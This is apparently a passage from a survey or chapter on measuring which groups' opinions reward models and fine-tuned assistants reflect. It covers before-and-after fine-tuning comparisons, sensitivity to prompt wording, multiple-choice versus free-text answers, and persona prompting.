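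In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared a reward model's preferences with those of the assistant trained on it. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling 7B reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. For the 21 countries that Gallup had asked Americans to rate, the reward model's ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' 2017 ranking and at 0.85 with their 2023 ranking.

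Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries for each language model by how predictable each completed sentence was under that model. The ranking from Starling's assistant, which was trained on this reward model, correlated poorly with the reward model's ranking and was much like that of the Mistral model the assistant was built on. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up in training. The formula for the ideal assistant covers every prompt, but training adjusts the assistant only on the prompts the developer uses, and any effect on other prompts depends on how the assistant generalises.

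However, the test may have missed a moderate influence. The predictability of a sentence depends partly on how common the country's name is, which fine-tuning hardly changes. According to the formula, the reward determines the change from the starting model, not the final ranking. A more sensitive test would check whether fine-tuning raised the probability of the countries that the reward model favoured.

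The match with American opinion doesn't show whose judgements the reward model learned, either. GPT-4 supplied Starling's preference labels, so no American rater chose between the answers. Citizens of many other countries would probably also rank Canada and Japan near the top and North Korea at the bottom.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Comparing an assistant with the model it started from helps to separate the effects of fine-tuning from the habits of pretraining. For two answers to the same prompt, the change in log-odds is

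D = log[π_after(y₁)/π_after(y₂)] − log[π_before(y₁)/π_before(y₂)].

At the ideal solution, D equals (r₁ − r₂)/β, where r₁ − r₂ is the difference between the two answers' rewards in fine-tuning. Suppose a model gave group B's favourite answer 5% of the time before fine-tuning and 30% afterwards. It still usually gives group A's favourite, so its answers agree more with A, but D is 2.1 in favour of B's. Regressing D on several groups' ratings would measure which groups' judgements the *change* follows.

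Christian and colleagues applied the same idea to any pair of models, treating the difference between their log-probabilities as an implicit reward. They found that raw differences gave too much importance to words that neither model would use, so they multiplied each difference by the word's average probability under the two models. To test this, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority. The weighted score identified those words better than the alternatives they tried.

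Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions, which people in seven countries had answered, to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, but the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap in agreement favouring Americans over Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and the gap favouring Americans over Chinese respondents grew from 1.4 to 3.1. The other assistants they tested showed similar trends, with little change for Germany or Australia relative to the US. Some of the shift may be due to the survey format, because fine-tuned models' answers are less evenly spread and so match divided populations less well.

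Testing a model after training on sample answers, and again after preference training, can also separate the effects of the two. In another test, Ryan and colleagues had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. The pretrained models did about equally well on all three. Training one Mistral model on sample answers improved its accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Preference training afterwards had much smaller effects.

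In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced models' opinions through both stages using 550 questions adapted from PRISM. At successive points in training, they collected five free-text answers to each question and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Training a small Llama model on example answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, most of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, another set of example answers, barely changed the neutral share and raised support by 15 points.

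Preference training usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. A group's labels can't move an assistant towards that group's view of immigration if both answers in every pair take the same position. When the researchers built pairs with clearly different positions, preference training changed the model's stance in ways that depended on the training algorithm. Even on the ordinary data, though, reinforcement learning raised support by 20 points on climate change, while DPO on the same dataset raised opposition by 10.

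The people who write sample answers may therefore influence an assistant's opinions more than the raters who choose between answers do. An audit of preference labels alone would miss the writers' influence.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. When the prompt named no group, both kinds of model leaned towards white raters, as described earlier, and matched people with a college degree best. The pretrained models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most tuned models were closest to the youngest. Tuning therefore seems to have changed which age group the models match, but because tuning combines sample answers with preference labels, we can't tell from this comparison whether raters caused the change.

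Even comparing the model immediately before and after preference training cannot isolate the effect of the raters' judgements, because reinforcement learning also passes on leanings that the reward model acquired in its own pretraining. Only changing the labels and retraining can separate the two influences.

### How wording changes a reward model's verdict

The measured preference also depends on how the researcher presents the question. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five leading reward models on pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. Their original prompt was "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and they presented each scenario as the reply. One model, with 70 billion parameters, gave the more pleasant scenario the higher score in only 42% of pairs, worse than guessing. When they changed the prompt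 to a request for a description of a pleasant situation, its accuracy rose to 69%. The other four also improved, and all five scored between 69% and 79%.

A scenario is an odd reply to a yes-or-no question but makes sense when the prompt asks for one. On another set of moral judgements, a similar change raised the same model's accuracy from 39% to nearly 100%. The low scores were due much more to the format than to any inability of the model to recognise a pleasant or acceptable situation.

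Wording can also reverse a measured leaning. One reward model preferred the sentence that contradicted a stereotype in 59% of pairs, but in 45% after the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text. In a test comparing male, female and neutral pronouns, a similar instruction changed between 9% and 32% of individual decisions. Processing the same inputs in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of decisions, so some of those preferences were barely larger than rounding error.

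The problem could affect comparisons between groups too. Elle used one question format for the main experiments and saw no major sensitivity to the prompt, but checked this on a particular survey question. If a reward model appears closer to women under one wording and closer to men under an equally natural one, neither result describes the model in general. A researcher should repeat the analysis with several wordings and report the range of each group's result.

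### Multiple-choice opinions and free text

An assistant's multiple-choice answers may also differ from its free-text answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models of the time on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four choices from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When they were not told to choose an option, several GPT models gave no valid answers, and most invalid answers presented arguments for both sides.

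The researchers then compared forced multiple-choice answers with free-text answers from GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model. The free-text prompts asked for pieces such as a blog post or opinion piece, but still demanded a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement changed in the other direction, which suggests that the format affected the models' general tendency to agree as well as the positions they took. Rewording the multiple-choice question also changed the models' answers. Across ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 statements and Mistral on 14.

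Later work has moved towards realistic requests. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, giving about 2.5 million prompts. Bhatia and colleagues' free-text method is part of this trend. Survey studies continue, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found significant differences between ways of getting a multiple-choice answer from the same model. It cites earlier evidence that the most probable first word or symbol often does not match the answer the model goes on to write. This matters for Occhipinti and colleagues, who relied on the probabilities of the answer letters and did not compare their results with generated text.

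A model can also agree closely with a group on each survey question but match it poorly overall. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared models with national populations and found high average agreement but different patterns of correlation between answers. Suppose half of a group answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A model that picks yes or no at random for each question matches the group's even split on both, but half the time it gives a combination of answers that nobody in the group gave.

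Free text is closer to ordinary use but harder to compare with a group's views, because the group's members have not written matching essays. A classifier can label each essay as for or against, but this discards differences in tone and emphasis that groups may care about. A more direct method is to collect an assistant's answers to ordinary requests, along with plausible alternatives, and have raters from each group compare them.

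### Telling a model to judge as a given group

Some researchers name a group in the prompt and check whether the model's judgements move towards that group's. Occhipinti and colleagues did this with 23 models, using profiles of gender, age, ethnicity and education. The profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 pretrained models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the match improved for five, stayed the same for two and got worse for five.

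Differences between groups are not visible in the average. On offensiveness, telling tuned models to judge as a Black person reduced their alignment with Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares each group's real difference from the average rater with the shift the profile produced in tuned models, both converted to points on the five-point rating scale.

| Task and group | Raters' real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
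|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, white | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.11 | +0.01 |

The profile for women raised offensiveness ratings, although women rated almost exactly like the average person. Occhipinti and colleagues describe such shifts as stereotypes. On politeness, the models' ratings averaged about 2.5 without a profile, compared with 3.3 for people, so a profile that raised the ratings usually improved the match, largely regardless of the group it named. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. A useful control would be to name a different group in the profile. If a profile for Asian raters brings a model just as close to Black raters as a profile for Black raters does, the gain does not come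 from representing Black raters' views.

Sun and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects. Naming Black people in the question brought GPT-3.5's offensiveness ratings closer to Black raters' but had no effect on GPT-4's, and it moved both models' politeness ratings further from theirs. Elle found small effects for reward models with three kinds of prompt. The effect size was 0.09 for a short self-description, 0.15 for an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and 0.06 for a question and answer stating the person's attribute.

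Even complete success would not show which group a model follows by default. Suppose an assistant chooses group A's preferred answer on 75% of contested pairs in ordinary use, but chooses group B's 90% of the time when told to answer as a member of B. The model can predict B's judgements, but its default still favours A. The result also would not show that B's raters influenced fine-tuning, since a model can learn to imitate a group from pretraining text alone. In Occhipinti and colleagues' experiments, the models that had not yet been instruction-tuned improved most consistently. The default matters more for most users because few ask an assistant to judge as somebody else would.
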